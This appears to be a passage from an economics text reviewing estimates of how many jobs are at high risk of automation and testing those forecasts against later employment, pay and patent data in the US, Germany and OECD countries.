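Katharina Dengler and Britta Matthes, of Germany's Institute for Employment Research, judged for themselves which of the tasks listed for each occupation in a German database computers could replace. They counted a task as replaceable if a computer could do it by following programmable rules, and an occupation as high risk if more than 70 percent of its tasks were replaceable. In 2015 they put 15 percent of German jobs in high-risk occupations, close to the 12 percent that Arntz and colleagues found for Germany.

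Dengler and Matthes's estimate is task-based, but it gives every worker in an occupation the same score, so it shows no variation between them. Their total is low because they judged tasks one at a time instead of asking whether a whole job could be automated. Their score is the share of an occupation's tasks that computers could do. An occupation that scores 72 percent is at high risk by their definition, although people would still do the other 28 percent.

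German workers' own expectations were similar. *No need for automation angst but automation policies* (Arnold, Arntz and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey in which 13 percent expected a machine to do their job within ten years, and only a third of those worried about their job security. Workers know more about their own tasks than any database records, but they do not necessarily know what machines will be able to do.

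| Estimate | Judgement about machines | Source of task data | Share at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 70 labelled occupations | O\*NET, by occupation | US 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues | Frey and Osborne's 702 scores | PIAAC, by worker, with broad occupation groups | US 9%, 21 countries 9% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | The same 70 labels | PIAAC, by worker, with detailed occupations for Canada | US 10%, 32 countries 14% |
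| Dengler and Matthes | Their own, task by task | German database, by occupation | Germany 15% |

### Why 47 became 9

Differences between workers do not by themselves lower the number of jobs at risk. Suppose two occupations are the same size and each occupation's score is the average risk of its workers.

| | Risks of individual workers | Average | At high risk, counting occupations | At high risk, counting workers |
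|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation A | Half 0.95, half 0.6 | 0.775 | 100% | 50% |
| Occupation B | Half 0.8, half 0.4 | 0.6 | 0% | 50% |
| Both together | | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |

Counting workers individually changes who is classed as at risk, but the share at risk stays at half. That share falls only if more workers drop below the risk threshold in occupations like A than rise above it in occupations like B.

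The share of jobs at high risk can also fall only so far. If an occupation's average risk is 0.9, at most a third of its workers can be below 0.7, because nobody's risk can exceed 1 and a larger group would pull the average below 0.9. In Coelli and Borland's recalculation, occupations scoring 0.9 or more held 31 percent of American jobs, so at least 21 percent of all jobs would stay at high risk. Repeating the calculation in narrower bands, and including occupations with scores down to 0.7, raises that minimum to 29 percent.

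Variation around Frey and Osborne's scores therefore cannot produce 9 percent unless the average risk also falls. By Coelli and Borland's figures, it fell from at least 0.52 across American jobs in the original scores to 0.38 in the PIAAC model. Part of the fall may come from how Arntz and colleagues matched scores to workers, because the copies of each worker start with equal weights regardless of how many people each occupation employs.

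#### The test with typical workers

In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) tried to isolate the effect of variation within occupations. They ran the same model on each worker's own answers and on the median answers for the worker's occupation. The model put 9 percent of American workers at high risk with individual answers and 38 percent with the medians. In *Digitalization and the Future of Work*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2019) conclude that data and method explain only a small part of the difference between 9 and 47 percent, and that variation within occupations explains much of the rest. In their view, workers in seemingly automatable occupations specialise in different tasks that are hard to automate.

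The test depends on using the median. If a third of an office's clerks train colleagues, a third give presentations and a third negotiate with suppliers, each for a fifth of the day, the median for each task is zero because most clerks don't do it. The model then scores a typical clerk who does only automatable work, although every clerk in the office spends a fifth of the day on one of these other tasks.

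The results suggest that something like this happened. If workers' risks were spread evenly around those of the typical profiles, at least half of the 38 percent, or 19 percent of all workers, would have stayed above the line, but only 9 percent did. This fits the claim that workers specialise, but it weakens the case against occupation-level forecasts in general, because average task shares would have picked up the training, presentations and negotiating, and O\*NET reports averages of workers' ratings.

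#### The 39 groups

In a footnote to their audit, Coelli and Borland instead attribute most of the gap between 47 and 9 percent to the PIAAC data, which sort American workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and cover a limited list of tasks. For example, if a group contained equal numbers of tellers and travel agents who gave indistinguishable survey answers, the model would predict an automation probability of about 0.54 for everyone in it. The tellers would then drop out of the high-risk category, even if they all did the same tasks.

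The footnote refers to a separate unpublished paper and gives no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to check. But Borland and Coelli knew the method well. Two years earlier, in *Are Robots Taking Our Jobs?*, they had used it with Zierahn's help to estimate that about 9 percent of Australian jobs were at high risk of automation.

The OECD's estimate is the main evidence against the explanation that broad occupational groups lowered the figure. Nedelkoska and Quintini could distinguish 440 occupations in the data they used to fit their model, and still found only 10 percent of US jobs at high risk. If broad groups were the main cause, detailed codes should have brought the figure much closer to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent. Coelli and Borland's other point, about the limited list of tasks, applies to both studies. When survey answers only partly explain the labels, a model's predictions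 cluster in the middle and few reach the high-risk threshold of 0.7. The OECD's median of 0.48 is consistent with that.

None of this shows how much of the gap comes from real differences between workers. Osborne and Frey, who doubt that tasks vary much within an occupation, asked the OECD in 2018 to publish the distribution of risk within each occupation, which would help answer the question. Frey repeated the complaint in the New Statesman (2020).

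In their 2018 reply, Osborne and Frey also argued that differences between workers in the same occupation might not last. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor. Similarly, if three quarters of bookkeepers spend some time with clients or colleagues, a firm could give all that contact to a few of them and automate the work of the rest. A score based on each person's present tasks would miss this possibility.

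### What the surveys leave untested

The PIAAC studies describe work better, but they still rely on the Oxford researchers' labels for which jobs machines can do. If those researchers were wrong about accountants, the error carries over into both models. Some of what the models learned from the labels is also out of date. Arntz and colleagues' model predicts a much lower risk for workers who spend time programming, although AI now does much of that work.

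A later OECD study, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* by Julie Lassébie and Glenda Quintini (2022), replaced the labels for whole occupations with AI experts' ratings of about 100 individual skills and abilities. But it linked the ratings to jobs through O\*NET, so it left out the differences between individual workers that had motivated the earlier studies.

None of these estimates uses information about what happened to anyone's job, because the surveys record a worker's tasks at one date and the researchers did not follow up to see who was still employed. Arntz and colleagues state that their 9 percent is not a forecast of job losses. Official employment statistics cover later years, but they count people by occupation and do not record what each person does. Comparing a forecast with those statistics therefore requires a score for each occupation.

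## Employment records: did occupations forecast to shrink do so?

A backtest compares a forecast with what later happened. Frey and Osborne's 2013 scores are easy to backtest because they use the same occupation codes as official US employment statistics, so researchers can compare each occupation's score with the later change in its number of workers.

In most of these comparisons, employment in the high-scoring occupations grew, but more slowly than in other occupations. The size of the gap and how much credit the scores deserve for predicting it both vary a great deal with the design of the test.

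### Five years of American employment

Coelli and Borland followed their audit of Frey and Osborne's method with the most direct test of its results. They used 701 of the 702 occupations, leaving out hunters and trappers because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no employment figures for them. Coelli and Borland then fitted a straight line,

$$g_o = a + b\,P_o + u_o,$$

where $g_o$ is the percentage growth of employment in occupation $o$ from 2013 to 2018, $P_o$ is its automation probability and $u_o$ is everything else. Occupations counted in proportion to their size in 2013.

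The estimates of $a$ and $b$ were 13.0 and −6.59. On this line, an occupation with a probability of 0.05 grew by 12.7 percent over the five years and one with a probability of 0.95 grew by 6.7 percent. The gap of about 6 points is unlikely to be chance, since the margin of error on $b$ runs from about −11 to −2. But the scores explain only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth.

The result is weaker if the test uses only Frey and Osborne's high-risk category. Employment grew by 7.4 percent in occupations scored 0.7 or more and by 10.9 percent in the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. At those rates, the high-risk occupations' share of all jobs fell from 48.3 percent in 2013 to about 47.5 percent in 2018. If machines had removed every high-risk job at a steady pace over twenty years, a quarter of them would have gone by 2018.

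Personal care aides, who help elderly and disabled people with daily life, accounted for nearly a fifth of the growth in the high-risk group. Their number rose from 1.14 million to more than 2 million. Frey and Osborne's model had put them at high risk of automation.

Coelli and Borland repeated the test for 2010 to 2018, starting in the year of the employment data behind the 47 percent estimate. The coefficient was −7.05, barely larger in magnitude than for 2013 to 2018, and its margin of error just includes zero. Together, the two estimates imply that occupations at both ends of the scale grew by about 4 percent between 2010 and 2013, and that the gap between them opened only afterwards. The recovery from the 2008 recession may have hidden the gap at first.

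### What the routine categories already explained

Economists had predicted since 2003 that computers would reduce the demand for routine work. Coelli and Borland therefore asked whether Frey and Osborne's scores predicted anything that this older theory did not. They added the four categories of the 2003 table to the equation, so that they compared each occupation mainly with others in the same category.

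The coefficient on the automation probability shrank from −6.59 to −2.69 and was no longer statistically significant, mostly because the regression controlled for occupation category. Routine cognitive occupations, such as clerks and cashiers, grew by about 1 percent over the five years, while each of the other three categories grew by 11 or 12 percent. Using the routine task intensity index in place of the categories moved the coefficient even closer to zero, to −1.59.

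The coefficient fell because the scores and the categories largely overlap. Frey and Osborne rated the jobs of 81 percent of workers in routine cognitive occupations as high risk, compared with 12 percent in non-routine cognitive occupations. A forecaster who knew only which jobs were routine clerical would have done about as well as one who knew all 701 scores.

This does not show that the scores were wrong. The smaller coefficient still has the sign the scores predict, and its margin of error, from about −8 to +3, includes the original −6.59. If computers did hold back clerical employment, Frey and Osborne were right about clerks, but others had correctly forecast this earlier.

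Frey and Osborne had called existing frameworks inadequate for technology that reaches beyond routine tasks, but their own scores did badly on non-routine manual work. The scores put 49 percent of employment in that category, which includes cooks, cleaners and care workers, at high risk, yet it grew as fast as managerial and professional employment. Part of the growth came from personal care aides, whose numbers probably rose more because of an ageing population than because of technology.

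Coelli and Borland also tested the perception and manipulation bottleneck separately from the scores, which rise with dexterity although the theory implies they should fall. They ranked occupations by how much perception and manipulation work they involve. Employment grew about 6 points more slowly in the lowest third than in the middle third, as the theory implies. It also grew somewhat more slowly in the highest third than in the middle, but that difference could be due to chance. Over these five years, the bottleneck theory therefore predicted employment slightly better than the scores that were supposed to express it.

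### A larger gap in 21 countries

Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez followed 38 broad occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 for the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021). Employment grew by 6 percent in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18 percent in the safer half.

Their measure of risk comes from Nedelkoska and Quintini, who built it from worker surveys. An occupation's risk is the share of its workers who score 0.7 or more. That share ranged from 1.1 percent for chief executives and senior officials to 50.1 percent for food preparation assistants, with an average of 18 percent. In the headline comparison, "high risk" means only that an occupation is in the upper half of the ranking, and in most of those occupations the majority of workers scored below 0.7.

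The comparison also gives every occupation equal weight, however few people it employs, which raises the average growth rate. Average growth across the occupations was 12 percent, but total employment grew by 8.4 percent on average in the 21 countries, so the smaller occupations must have grown faster than the larger ones.

Only a few occupations shrank. Employment fell most, by 13.5 percent, among clerical support workers outside the main clerical groups. It also fell among metalworkers, printers and skilled farm workers, and all of these occupations were in the half at higher risk of automation. But food preparation assistants, the occupation at highest risk, grew faster than any other except information technology professionals. As with personal care aides in the United States, customers wanted more of the service, and the machines that might have provided it either did not exist or were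 not widely adopted.

The OECD concludes that its risk estimates were good predictors of employment growth. They predicted the ranking of occupations by growth fairly well, but automation is only one possible reason. In 2012 the riskier half of occupations employed 74 percent of workers with little education and 13 percent of highly educated ones. Over the next seven years, the share of people with little education in the working-age population fell by 4 percentage points on average. Professional occupations would have grown relative to manual ones even without any improvement in machines, because more people qualified for them.

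Georgieff and Milanez found that countries with more jobs at risk of automation in 2012 did not have slower employment growth, even after allowing for differences in wealth, taxes and labour market institutions. These countries tended to have faster growth in output per worker. The productivity effect would produce this pattern, but with 21 countries many other explanations also fit.

### The occupations that did shrink

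A test based on averages can miss sharp falls in employment in individual occupations. Michael Handel, Autor's co-author on the survey of workers' tasks, looked at individual occupations in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. He used official records to track employment in 27 occupations that widely cited works on automation had named as examples of jobs in danger.

Employment in the 27 occupations Handel studied as at risk from automation grew by 7.5 percent between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6 percent for American employment as a whole. The ten occupations that only recent robots and AI could plausibly threaten, such as truck drivers, interpreters and fast food workers, grew by 13.9 percent. The other 17, which earlier computing had already affected, grew by 2.7 percent.

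Four of the 27 lost more than a quarter of their jobs:

| Occupation | Change, 1999–2009 | Change, 2008–2018 | Frey and Osborne's view in 2013 | Main cause of the later fall, according to Handel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −51% | High risk (0.99) | "Do not call" registers and caller ID |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −41% | Medium risk (0.48) | Offshoring |
| Surgeons | −8% | −30% | Low risk | Unclear, but probably not robots |
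| Journalists | −20% | −28% | Low risk | Loss of readers and advertising to the internet |

Telemarketing and journalism both shrank, but Frey and Osborne's scores identified only telemarketers as at risk. Telemarketing shrank largely because people gained ways to avoid the calls, so even this success is weak evidence that machines had learned to do the work. The internet cut newspapers' income but did not automate the writing of articles, and a score based on tasks cannot account for a technology that destroys the market for an occupation's product.

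The fall in programmer employment partly reflects how software jobs are titled. American employers had 176,000 fewer programmers in 2018 than in 2008, but 429,000 more software engineers for applications, a related occupation. A 2008 forecast that programmers would lose 41 percent of their jobs would have been accurate, but badly wrong if read as a forecast of demand for people who write software.

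Handel also checked the Bureau's own forecasts, which Frey and Osborne had criticised for lagging behind technology. The Bureau had expected telemarketers to lose 11 percent of their jobs between 2008 and 2018 and programmers 3 percent, but both occupations shrank far more than that. It also greatly underestimated growth in the numbers of interpreters, fast food workers and warehouse labourers. Its forecast of 7.8 percent growth for the 27 occupations together was nevertheless almost exactly right.

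Very large declines were rare across the whole labour market. Handel calculated that an occupation losing 25 percent of its jobs every decade would shrink by 44 percent in twenty years, close to what a literal reading of the 47 percent estimate implies. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, and they held 9 percent of jobs in 1999. The comparison is fair if the estimate is read as a forecast of job losses, as Handel reads it.

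#### Labels that matched declines already under way

Handel's list of the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018 is another check on the 70 labels. Eight of the 30 are among the 37 occupations that the Oxford researchers labelled automatable: data entry keyers, sewing machine operators, switchboard operators, file clerks, sheet metal workers, couriers, credit clerks and medical transcriptionists. None of the 33 that they labelled not automatable is on the list.

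The labels therefore did distinguish declining jobs from others. But most of those years came before the 2013 workshop, and several of these occupations had been shrinking for a long time. The researchers may have recognised work that software or machinery was already taking over, which is easier than predicting what new technology will do. Cashiers, paralegals and forklift drivers were also labelled automatable and were expected to decline next, but their numbers grew between 2008 and 2018, with paralegals up 14 percent.

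### Whether machines took over the work

Employment figures alone cannot show whether an occupation was automated. In *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) instead used a direct measure, 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. Their study therefore tests the adoption of automation, the step between what machines can do and what happens to employment.

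Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to future automation together explained about 15 percent of the variation in how automated jobs were. Twenty-five ordinary job features from O\*NET explained about 55 percent, and the vulnerability measures added little once these were included. The strongest single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work, which fits assembly lines better than AI.

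The best predictors were also the same at the end of the period as at the beginning. If machine learning had made new kinds of work automatable by 2019, the mix of automated jobs should have started to change, but it had not. The two vulnerability measures were designed to predict future automation, but they mainly identified jobs where automation had already begun.

Scholl and Hanson then compared changes over time and found that jobs that became more automated did not, on average, gain or lose pay or employment. Only one of the six statistical terms that might have shown an effect was significant, and it linked more automation to more employment. These results are consistent with task-based models, in which displacement and productivity effects can cancel, but the measure could also have been too noisy to detect any effect.

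The average level of automation in the expert reports did not rise in twenty years, which is hard to believe of a period in which most offices moved their records and communications online. Scholl and Hanson accept that the experts' standards may have drifted, so that a job called highly automated in 1999 would have seemed only moderately automated in 2019. Such drift would hide real increases in automation and could weaken any measured link between those increases and employment. Scholl and Hanson also allow that automation may affect employment in narrow groups, such as jobs that use robots, without the effect appearing in the average.

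Hanson added a note in May 2025 to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, saying that five more years of data did not change the results much. The new data extend the test past the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but only by a couple of years.

### Tests that reach past 2019

The regressions by Coelli and Borland, the OECD's comparison and Handel's figures all end before the pandemic. Handel used the Bureau's projections for 2019–29 instead of the next set because employment in 2020 was so abnormal that any growth rate starting from that year would be misleading.

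ITIF found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's score and its loss of jobs from 2013 to the end of 2021. The scores therefore account for about 7 percent of the differences in growth, which is more than in Coelli and Borland's test but still little. ITIF also pointed to insurance underwriters, who had one of the highest scores but gained 16.4 percent in employment, and to recreational therapists, who had the lowest score but lost 8.9 percent. With more than 600 occupations, some exceptions like these would turn up even if the scores predicted job losses very well.

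Kristen Broady, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared employment and annual pay in 2019 and 2024 across occupations at high, moderate and low risk of automation by Frey and Osborne's scores. Employment did worse in the high- and moderate-risk groups than in the low-risk group, while pay rose in all three. The result has the same direction as before the pandemic.

A comparison of 2019 with 2024 cannot separate the effects of automation from those of the pandemic. The closures of 2020 emptied restaurants and shops, and waiters, cashiers and retail salespeople all have automation scores above 0.9. Some of these workers moved to other jobs, and some customers kept ordering online. The OECD also expected the pandemic to speed up automation, because companies wanted fewer people in close contact. If a restaurant reopened with ordering screens and half its waiters, the job losses would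 be an effect of both the pandemic and automation.

The number of bank tellers, who scored 0.98, has also fallen far since 2010, partly because customers now bank online.

### Pay, tenure and the people who leave

The number of workers in an occupation can stay level while individual workers leave and are replaced. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) therefore argues that a study of employment totals alone would miss job separations, unemployment and changes in the skills a job requires. It also describes the results of earlier comparisons of AI exposure scores with employment and wages as mixed.

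The OECD found that average tenure, the time workers had been with their employer, fell more between 2012 and 2019 in occupations at higher risk of automation, after adjusting for age. For each additional 10 percentage points of risk, tenure fell by a further 0.8 percent, or roughly one month over the seven years. The fall was greatest among older workers. The employment rate of people with little education did not fall relative to other people's, because their number shrank along with the jobs open to them. But those who remained in work were increasingly concentrated in the riskiest occupations.

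*Technology-induced job loss risk, disability and all-cause mortality in Norway* followed individuals rather than occupations. People who had worked in occupations with high routine task intensity were less likely to be employed 16 years later, and more likely to be on a disability pension or to have died. The differences were smaller in comparisons between siblings of the same sex, so family background explains part of them. Frey and Osborne's scores gave similar results for men but only small differences for women.

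The Norwegian study's 16-year follow-up must have begun well before the scores were published in 2013, so its result does not confirm a prediction. It is better evidence that the scores identify occupations where careers had already been going badly for some time, at least for men. Offshoring may have contributed as much as automation, since routine work is also the easiest to move abroad.

*The Second Computerization Wave*, a master's thesis by van Heijningen (2020), compared the scores with employment and pay in the United States and Britain from 2012 onwards. Employment growth was lower in occupations with higher scores, as others had found, but pay in those occupations grew faster, especially in low-skilled work. A fall in demand alone should have held their pay down. The thesis is weak evidence on its own, and its British results depend on an imperfect match between the two countries'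 occupation codes.

If the result is right, it has at least three possible explanations, of which only the first involves automation. Machines may have taken over the easiest tasks and left better-paid ones, as happened to accounting clerks. Employers in restaurants, shops and care may have had trouble finding staff as unemployment fell. Or minimum wages may have risen, which raises pay most in low-skilled jobs and may reduce hiring.

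### Why the tests give different answers

| Test | What defines risk | Occupations and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | Frey and Osborne's scores | 701 in the US, 2013–18, weighted by size | High-risk +7.4%, others +10.9% |
| Georgieff and Milanez | Nedelkoska and Quintini's scores | 38 in 21 countries, 2012–19, unweighted | Riskier half +6%, safer half +18% |
| Handel | Named as an example in works on automation | 27 in the US, 2008–18 | Named occupations +7.5%, all jobs +6.6% |
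| Scholl and Hanson | Expert reports of actual automation | 832 in the US, 1999–2019 | Changes in automation predict neither pay nor employment |
| ITIF | Frey and Osborne's scores | More than 600 in the US, 2013–21 | Correlation with job loss of 0.26 |

The largest disagreement is between the OECD's gap of 12 points and the 3.5-point gap in Coelli and Borland's American data. The OECD's longer period explains only part of the difference, since the gap per year is 1.7 points in its comparison and 0.7 in the American one.

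Differences between the risk measures probably explain more. Nedelkoska and Quintini's method moved many office jobs towards the middle of the scale and left manual and elementary work at the top, so the OECD's ranking follows education closely. Frey and Osborne's scores put accountants, loan officers and paralegals among the jobs at highest risk, and many of these white-collar jobs kept growing. The OECD's measure also benefits from using only 38 broad occupations, because the peculiarities of single jobs average out and long trends, such as the growth of professional work, show up clearly.

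Without controls, Coelli and Borland's equation shows that occupations with high automation scores grew more slowly. When the equation includes the routine categories, five years of data are not enough to tell whether the scores add anything to knowing which jobs are routine. The OECD's comparison between occupations has no such control, and a version that allowed for education or routine work might well have found a much smaller gap.

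Handel's sample tests a narrower question, namely how well writers on automation choose their examples. They choose examples because they are vivid, and a vivid example may be a job where a striking machine has just appeared, whether or not employers are buying it. The sample is less informative about occupations that nobody mentioned.

Much of the public disagreement comes from confusing relative with absolute decline. Every group of high-risk occupations in these tests gained jobs, which ITIF and Handel treat as evidence against the forecast. But these occupations grew more slowly than the rest, which the OECD treats as evidence for it. Both can be true in a growing economy. A worker deciding whether to train for an occupation may care most about the relative trend, while a government worried about mass unemployment needs the absolute one.

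### What would count against a claim about feasibility

Osborne and Frey say they estimated only what machines could do. If so, these employment figures cannot refute their estimates. Coelli and Borland accept this and claim only that a good forecast of what technology can do should help explain which occupations grow.

That is a reasonable minimum, since technology does affect employment, and it follows from Frey and Osborne's remark that the scores could serve as a rough timeline. The scores narrowly meet this minimum on their own, but not detectably after controlling for routine work.

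Evidence about whether a job can be automated has to come from what machines can do. In 2012 a San Francisco company demonstrated a machine that could make 350 hamburgers an hour and was meant to pay for itself within a year. The number of fast food workers grew by 30 percent between 2008 and 2018, which shows that restaurants did not replace their staff with such machines, but not that the machine failed to make hamburgers. The number of maids and housekeepers was almost unchanged over the same period, although robot vacuum cleaners had been on sale since 2002. But vacuuming is only one of a housekeeper's tasks, and Frey and Osborne's claim is about all of them.

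Whether the forecast for fashion models was right depends largely on what counts as doing their job. In 2022, ITIF listed them among the occupations with little chance of automation and cited their high automation score as evidence against Frey and Osborne's method. A year later, Frey and Osborne cited them as a success, because companies were by then generating many pictures of digital models. A catalogue can use a generated picture, but a designer who wants to see how a coat moves on a person still needs someone to wear it. Official employment figures would not settle the dispute, even if the number of models fell by half.

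Whether the label for taxi drivers was right also depends on the period it covers. If it described the equipment of 2013, it was wrong for most of the following decade, because driverless taxis took years of further engineering. If it meant that engineers would build driverless taxis within a decade or two, it looks increasingly right, and that period ends in 2033 at the latest.

Osborne and Frey defend giving no date for their forecast by pointing to the economist Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1960, also without a timetable, that computers would take over routine, rule-based office work. The decline of routine jobs that Autor, Levy and Murnane documented came after 1980. Someone who checked Simon's prediction after five or ten years might have rejected it, much as Coelli and Borland's five-year test counts against Frey and Osborne. The comparison helps them less than it seems to, because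 Simon had already identified routineness as what would make work vulnerable, and their own scores have so far predicted employment mainly through routineness.

The scores are also probabilities, so single exceptions cannot refute them. Among twenty occupations scored 0.95, one should turn out not to be fully automatable, and underwriters or personal care aides might be such cases. The fair test in 2033 would be to count how many of the occupations scored around 0.9 a machine can then do in full. If it is about nine in ten, the method was sound, and if it is four or five in ten, the scores were too high. Employment figures would not settle the question, because most people in those occupations could still be at work even if machines could do their jobs, and employment could fall by half for other reasons.

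## Observed technology: how tasks change inside occupations

Frey and Osborne's scores rest on a judgement about what machines might do. Other researchers trace technology that already exists, through patents or the people companies employ to build it, and then study how work changed, including for people who kept the same job title.

### Change within and between occupations

The amount of routine work in an economy can fall because fewer people hold routine jobs or because people in each job do less routine work. If $s_o$ is the share of workers in occupation $o$ and $T_o$ is the share of routine tasks in their work, the change in the economy-wide average splits exactly into two parts:

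$$\Delta T = \sum_o \bar{s}_o\,\Delta T_o + \sum_o \bar{T}_o\,\Delta s_o,$$

where a bar marks the average of the start and end values. The first sum is change within occupations and the second is change between them.

Suppose clerks and nurses each make up half the workforce, and routine tasks fill 60 percent of clerks' work and 20 percent of nurses'. Ten years later, routine tasks fill only 50 percent of clerks' work, and clerks have shrunk to 45 percent of the workforce. The average routine share across the workforce has fallen from 40 to 33.5 percent. Of that 6.5-point fall, 4.75 points come from the change in what clerks do and 1.75 from clerks' smaller share of the workforce. A forecast that gives each occupation one fixed score misses the 4.75 points.

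Alexandra Spitz-Oener (2006), in *Technical Change, Job Tasks, and Rising Educational Demands*, measured change within occupations in West Germany, using the survey from which Gathmann and Schönberg calculated their distances. Occupations required more complex skills in the late 1990s than in 1979, and those that computerised fastest changed most. She attributed about 36 percent of the rise in workers' education to changes in the content of occupations. In the United States, Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), in *Within-Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, applied a decomposition like the one above to O\*NET data for 2005 to 2015 and found that most of the change in what workers do occurred within occupations.

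### AI and robot patents in Germany

A decomposition does not identify the technology behind the change. In *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation*, Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler (2024) tried to identify the role of AI and robots. They started with about 7 million European patent documents from 1990 to 2018. They used classification codes and keywords in titles and abstracts to find about 7,000 AI patents, and a code for programmable manipulators to find most of the robot patents.

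The industry that invents something is often not the one that uses it, since an IT company may patent a system that ends up in a machine factory. Gathmann and colleagues therefore used a table, built by other economists, that gives the probability that each type of patent is relevant to each industry. The exposure of industry $j$ in year $t$ is

$$\mathrm{AI}_{jt} = \sum_{s=1990}^{t} \ln\left(1 + P_{js}\right),$$

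where $P_{js}$ is the number of AI patents from year $s$ that the industry would probably use. Because of the logarithm, the first patent in a year adds 0.69 to the total and the tenth adds only about 0.10. The measure is higher in industries where more job advertisements ask for AI skills and more companies mention AI on their websites. The robot version closely follows the number of robots that factories installed.

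The researchers measured tasks using the German survey's 2006, 2012 and 2018 waves, in which 37,415 full-time employees reported whether they did each of 17 tasks frequently, occasionally or never. Someone who does four tasks, two of them routine, has a routine share of 50 percent. The researchers then tested whether workers' task shares changed more in industries where exposure rose faster, comparing people in the same occupation group to isolate change within occupations. After controlling for broad sector, they found that the mix of tasks in 2006 did not predict which industries later gained more patents, so changes in work probably did not drive the patents.

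The table gives the effect of raising exposure by one standard deviation, in percentage points of a worker's task mix.

| | Routine tasks | Abstract tasks | Manual tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, total effect | +1.19 | −1.28 | +0.09 |
| AI, within occupation groups | +1.00 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Robots, total effect | −0.89 | +0.56 | +0.33 |
| Robots, within occupation groups | −0.61 | +0.27 | +0.34 |

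Robots reduced routine work, as earlier research had found, while AI reduced abstract work and increased routine work. The other effects, including all those on manual work, could be due to chance. About 80 percent of AI's effect remains when the comparison is limited to people in the same occupation group. These groups are broad, so some of the change could be movement between more specific jobs within them, although Gathmann and colleagues report that most of it also occurs within narrower categories.

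The effects are small next to the differences between workers, whose routine shares have a standard deviation of about 15 points. But the routine share of the whole workforce fell by only 0.8 points between 2006 and 2018, so a one-point effect matters for the trend. The effect of AI on routine work grew from 0.4 points in 2006 to 0.9 in 2018, though the 2006 estimate could be due to chance.

### Less searching, more supervising

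Most of the fall in abstract work came from one task, gathering and documenting information. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI exposure reduced the probability that a worker did this task by about 3 percentage points. Gathmann and colleagues give the example of a broken machine, where a worker once had to study the handbook or call the service provider but an AI system can now diagnose the fault.

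The share of German workers who gathered information still rose, from 79 to 83 percent between 2006 and 2018, but the estimate implies that it rose less where AI patents accumulated. The result gives some support to Frey and Osborne's disputed labels for jobs like accounting, because gathering information was the abstract task on which AI had the clearest effect even before generative AI. However, a 3-point effect is far too small to show that AI was taking over the task or the whole job.

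The rise in routine work came entirely from monitoring or operating machines and technical processes. The survey classifies this work as routine, but the label fits badly. A person who supervises an algorithm is there partly to notice what its rules have missed, so the task is hard to write down as rules, which is how the 2003 model defines routine work. Gathmann and colleagues therefore separated "high-level" routine tasks, done by people who also work with a computer, from the rest. The rise was concentrated in the high-level group, which includes pilots and medical laboratory staff. The result was similar when they instead defined high-level tasks as those that employers do not often prescribe in detail.

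University graduates also did less information gathering, but they replaced it with other abstract work. Their probability of teaching or training others rose by about 6 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, twice the 3-point rise across the whole workforce over the period. Workers without a degree had no such gain, and the abstract share of their work fell. The paper calls this group low-skilled, though most of them have completed vocational training.

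### Changes of employer and of pay

Gathmann and colleagues used a two percent sample of German social security records to study what happened to workers in exposed industries. They followed workers for five years starting in 2004, 2010 and 2016, and compared people in the same occupation group and broad industry whose detailed industries differed in exposure.

| Outcome over five years | Effect of one standard deviation more AI exposure |
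|---|---|
| Days in employment | −0.5% |
| Probability of changing employer | +1.4 points (average 35.8%) |
| Probability of changing occupation group | +0.1 points (not significant) |
| Total earnings, all workers | −1.2% |
| Total earnings, no university degree | −2.5% |
| Total earnings, graduates who stayed with their employer | about +1.5% |

The loss of employment is about eight days over five years. The paper describes this as a seventh of a standard deviation, but its own descriptive figures put it closer to a seventieth. Robots had no effect on days worked and made people 1.8 percentage points less likely to change employer.

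About half of the extra moves between employers were within the same detailed industry, and the rest were to related industries. Workers were 3.9 percentage points more likely to end up in an industry with lower AI exposure, against an average of 8.7 percent. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because workers who start in a highly exposed industry have few more exposed industries to move to. Moves to better-paying and worse-paying firms rose equally.

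Earnings fell by 1.2 percent and days worked by 0.5 percent, so lower daily pay accounts for somewhat more than half of the loss. Workers without a degree lost earnings whether they stayed or moved. For them, the displacement effect seems to have outweighed the productivity effect, although a count of jobs by occupation would show almost none of this.

### Patents matched to the tasks of an occupation

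Gathmann and colleagues assign patents to industries. Another group of economists measures each occupation's exposure by comparing the wording of patents with the wording of task descriptions. *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021), an early version of this work, uses only breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. One example is a machine for making window glass, patented in the early 1900s. The patent's text resembles the task description for an occupation that includes glass blowers, and the machine soon displaced most skilled blowers.

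The early version followed American workers through tax and social security records. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure reduced a worker's later earnings by 1.3 percent on average. The loss was 2.5 percent for workers paid the most relative to others in the same occupation and industry. The larger loss for the best-paid workers was puzzling, since economists usually expect new technology to favour skilled workers.

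Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, later found a likely reason by splitting the measure in two. They used the language model GPT-4 to sort each occupation's tasks into routine and non-routine. They treated patents that resemble the routine tasks as labour-saving and patents that resemble the non-routine tasks as labour-augmenting, meaning that the technology makes workers more productive. Employment fell after labour-saving inventions and rose after labour-augmenting ones, which supports this reading.

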